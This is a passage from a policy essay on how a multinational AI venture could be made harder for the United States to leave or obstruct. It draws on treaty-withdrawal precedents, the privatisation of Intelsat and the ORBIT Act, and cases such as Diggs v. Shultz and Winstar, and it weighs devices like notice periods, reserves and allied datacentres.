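Some members of Congress want a stricter NATO law. A bill introduced on 24 September would cancel any withdrawal from NATO after 30 days unless Congress approved the withdrawal (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

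A president barred from leaving the venture could still refuse to cooperate. One participant at the Brookings meeting reported that European governments worry less about the United States formally leaving NATO than about it making the alliance unworkable, for example by blocking decisions or leaving important posts empty. Obstruction would be easier in an AI venture that followed MacAskill's design, because every major decision would need American votes. The founders could agree that a member's votes stop counting if its seat stays empty for 60 days. A member that attended but opposed everything would require a different rule, such as Intelsat's 1971 provision letting nearly all the other board members outvote the largest one.

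### Leaving 66 organisations at once

On 7 January 2026 the president announced in a memorandum that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties (Zelinsky, 2026, *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*). They included the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had consented to in 1992. The administration called them "contrary to the interests of the United States".

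The climate convention had passed the Senate by the required two-thirds vote and had lasted more than thirty years, but a president who wanted to leave it still did. An AI venture might be harder to leave because the United States could lose shares or datacentres, which it did not have in the climate convention.

The United States also announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. The WHO maintains that the withdrawal is invalid, because the American law on membership lets the country leave only if it pays its outstanding dues. Congress could put the same condition in the law on an AI venture. The allies would then have a reason to keep treating the United States as a member that still owes its debts, even if no American court heard the case.

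If the United States left the venture, a later president might want to rejoin. Whether a president could do so alone is another unresolved constitutional question, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026) in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* Some lawyers think the Senate's original consent would be enough. The statute approving an AI venture could avoid the dispute by authorizing presidents to rejoin on the same terms. The allies could help by keeping the US seat open, much as the United Nations did for Indonesia, which left in 1965 and resumed its place the next year.

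### When a later law contradicts the agreement

Congress can stop American courts from applying an agreement without ending it. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of Dominican sugar claimed that a treaty entitled them to the duty-free treatment that Hawaiian sugar received. The Supreme Court explained that treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, so if they conflict, judges apply the later one.

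The clearest modern example concerns Rhodesia, whose white minority government was under United Nations sanctions. In 1971 Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, although the United States had a treaty obligation to respect the sanctions. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) the D.C. Circuit accepted that the law violated the obligation but held that Congress was entitled to pass it. The United States remained a member of the United Nations throughout.

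Judges try to avoid finding that a statute conflicts with an international agreement. In 1987 Congress ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization's offices in the United States to close. A federal judge ruled the next year that the order did not cover the PLO's observer mission to the United Nations in New York, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement on the UN's headquarters.

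If Congress clearly banned exports of the venture's weights to an ally such as Germany, however, the ally would lose in an American court. American companies would have to obey the ban, just as officials obeyed the 1946 law that cut Britain off from atomic information. The United States would still owe Germany the weights under international law, because the Vienna Convention does not let a government use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Germany could demand compensation or suspend its own contributions.

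### How Washington let in Intelsat's competitors

Intelsat's members learned how much the United States could change while still a member. For twenty years American regulators had protected the organisation's income. For example, a policy called balanced loading required AT&T to put one satellite circuit into use for every undersea cable circuit, according to Rein and Frank.

The 1962 Act allowed other satellite systems if the "national interest" required them, and in November 1984 President Reagan determined that it did. Presidential Determination 85-2 allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, provided they sold or leased capacity for long periods and did not connect it to the public telephone network. His administration estimated that these limits would shield 90% of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition.

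A president could therefore abandon a policy central to the original bargain without a new statute or a formal change to the Intelsat agreement. Congress endorsed the decision in 1985 and set conditions. At least one foreign authority had to approve a competing system's use before the United States consulted Intelsat about it. If Intelsat's assembly did not recommend the system and the President still wanted to proceed, the Secretary of State had to send Congress the reasons and a plan for limiting the damage.

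Rein and Frank argued in 1989 that the United States still had an international duty to protect Intelsat from "significant economic harm", whatever its domestic policy on competition. Another member could have taken the United States to binding arbitration, but the other members accepted more competition in stages. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) found that Intelsat had repeatedly decided that more competition would not cause it significant harm, and that the United States had relaxed its limits on competition in response. By 1996, the United States planned to remove the last of these limits in January 1997.

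Because the members consented, it is hard to call this a breach. They consented after Washington had chosen its policy, and while Intelsat was losing business to fibre-optic cables, which the agreement did not block. Modern fibre-optic cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996.

The same could happen to an AI venture. The founding agreement might restrict frontier training by outside companies, with an exception for when the national interest required it. A president could then decide that the exception applied, perhaps because a Chinese laboratory had moved ahead. The venture would keep its members and datacentres but lose much of the advantage its investors had paid for. The founders should define the exception narrowly and require an independent arbitrator to review its use.

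### The end of Comsat's special position

By the late 1990s many in Congress wanted Intelsat to become an ordinary private company. GAO had reported in 1996 that most of Intelsat's members opposed abolishing the intergovernmental organisation. Congress could not order them to agree, but it could restrict what Intelsat sold in the United States.

*Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 1999) discusses a bill that went further. The bill would have required the United States to withdraw if Intelsat missed the deadline or did not privatize acceptably. The Congressional Budget Office warned that Comsat would then receive only the book value of its investment, which was less than the market value.

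The ORBIT Act, which Congress passed in March 2000, relied instead on access to the American market (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *United States Code, 2004 Edition*, 2004). Intelsat had until 1 April 2001 to privatize. If it privatized in a way that harmed competition, the FCC had to limit or refuse its access to the American market for most services beyond basic telephone calls and occasional television. Until it privatized, it could not offer additional services, and the United States would oppose its requests for new satellite positions. The FCC could not, however, cut off services required for national security.

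Intelsat's members agreed to privatize the organization, which transferred its assets to a private company on 18 July 2001. Between 2001 and 2004, Congress five times amended the deadlines or conditions for the share sales of Intelsat and its maritime counterpart, Inmarsat.

Until the day the Act took effect, Comsat was the only American company allowed to buy capacity directly from Intelsat. From then on, its customers could do so too. Comsat also lost most of its legal immunities as a signatory for anything it did after that date. Congress removed them "notwithstanding any other law or executive agreement", wording too clear for a court to find that an earlier agreement still applies.

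Comsat's investors had little reason to complain, because Congress had in 1962 reserved the right to amend the company's charter. They also benefited from the Act, which ended special rules on Comsat's directors and ownership that had limited its access to capital. Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of the company later that year. The section on direct access did not change existing contracts.

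The United States kept its seat in Intelsat and used access to its market to change who owned the organisation. Members of an AI venture should worry more about this kind of pressure than about a formal withdrawal. A future Congress could similarly bar American companies from using the joint model until the allies sold their shares or accepted new rules on the model's release.

### What would raise the cost of leaving

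The founders could use several devices to make an American exit slower or more expensive. These devices differ mainly in whether a president could get around them without help from Congress or the allies.

| Device | Who could undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period in the founding agreement | The members; in practice, the President | The members could amend it; the President could stop cooperating before it ended, in breach of the agreement |
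| American law against withdrawal | Congress; perhaps the President | Congress could repeal it by statute; the President could leave anyway and challenge the law |
| Prepaid funds in an American bank | The President or Congress | An emergency order could freeze the money, or a statute could block it |
| Prepaid funds in an allied country | The host government | Its own laws on freezing or seizing property |
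| Contracts that bind the US government | Congress or the agency that signed | Either could break them, but the government would normally owe damages |
| Datacentres and parts of the key held abroad | The host governments | Their own laws; the United States could still withhold chips and software updates |

A notice period for withdrawal gives the allies time to find other suppliers and copy essential records. NATO members must give a year's notice, and the same period here would cover at least one new generation of AI models. The founding agreement should require the United States to keep paying and providing computing power throughout that year. The lack of a withdrawal clause in MacAskill's draft offers less security than it seems to, because presidents have left treaties that had none.

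A statutory ban on withdrawal is worth having despite the doubts about the NATO law. Repealing it would take another statute, which senators could normally block with a filibuster. The ban would be strongest if Congress also forbade spending on withdrawal. A president might still ignore it, and the courts might not rule in time to help the venture.

Money would protect the allies better if the venture already held it. A reserve of $52 billion, one year's American share of a $100 billion budget, would let the allies run the venture at full size for a year if the United States stopped paying. Congress would have to appropriate the reserve first, and might reasonably refuse to leave so much money idle.

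The venture should keep part of its reserve outside the United States. A president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, as Carter did with Iranian assets in 1979. The venture could receive immunity from seizure as an international organisation, but a president could withdraw immunity granted by executive order with another order. If Congress put the immunity in the venture's own statute, only another statute could remove it.

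Contracts would help keep the United States in the venture even if Congress changed its mind. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress abolished the rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. An American agency could sign a similar contract to supply the venture with computing power for five years. Congress would then have to count damages as a cost of leaving, though they would not replace the lost computing power.

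Only the last device would let the allies continue with the same model. In MacAskill's design, the allies would have half the datacentres and could decrypt the weights together. An American president has no legal power to close a datacentre in Canada or take Japan's part of the key. The United States could still stop exports of replacement chips, so the allied datacentres should keep spare equipment and everything needed to train the next version.

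This protection has a drawback for the United States, because the allies could also use the model after a quarrel they had started. American negotiators might therefore accept allied datacentres only if the allies could not decrypt the weights without American consent. If the United States then left, the allies would still have the computers but could not run the model without its permission.
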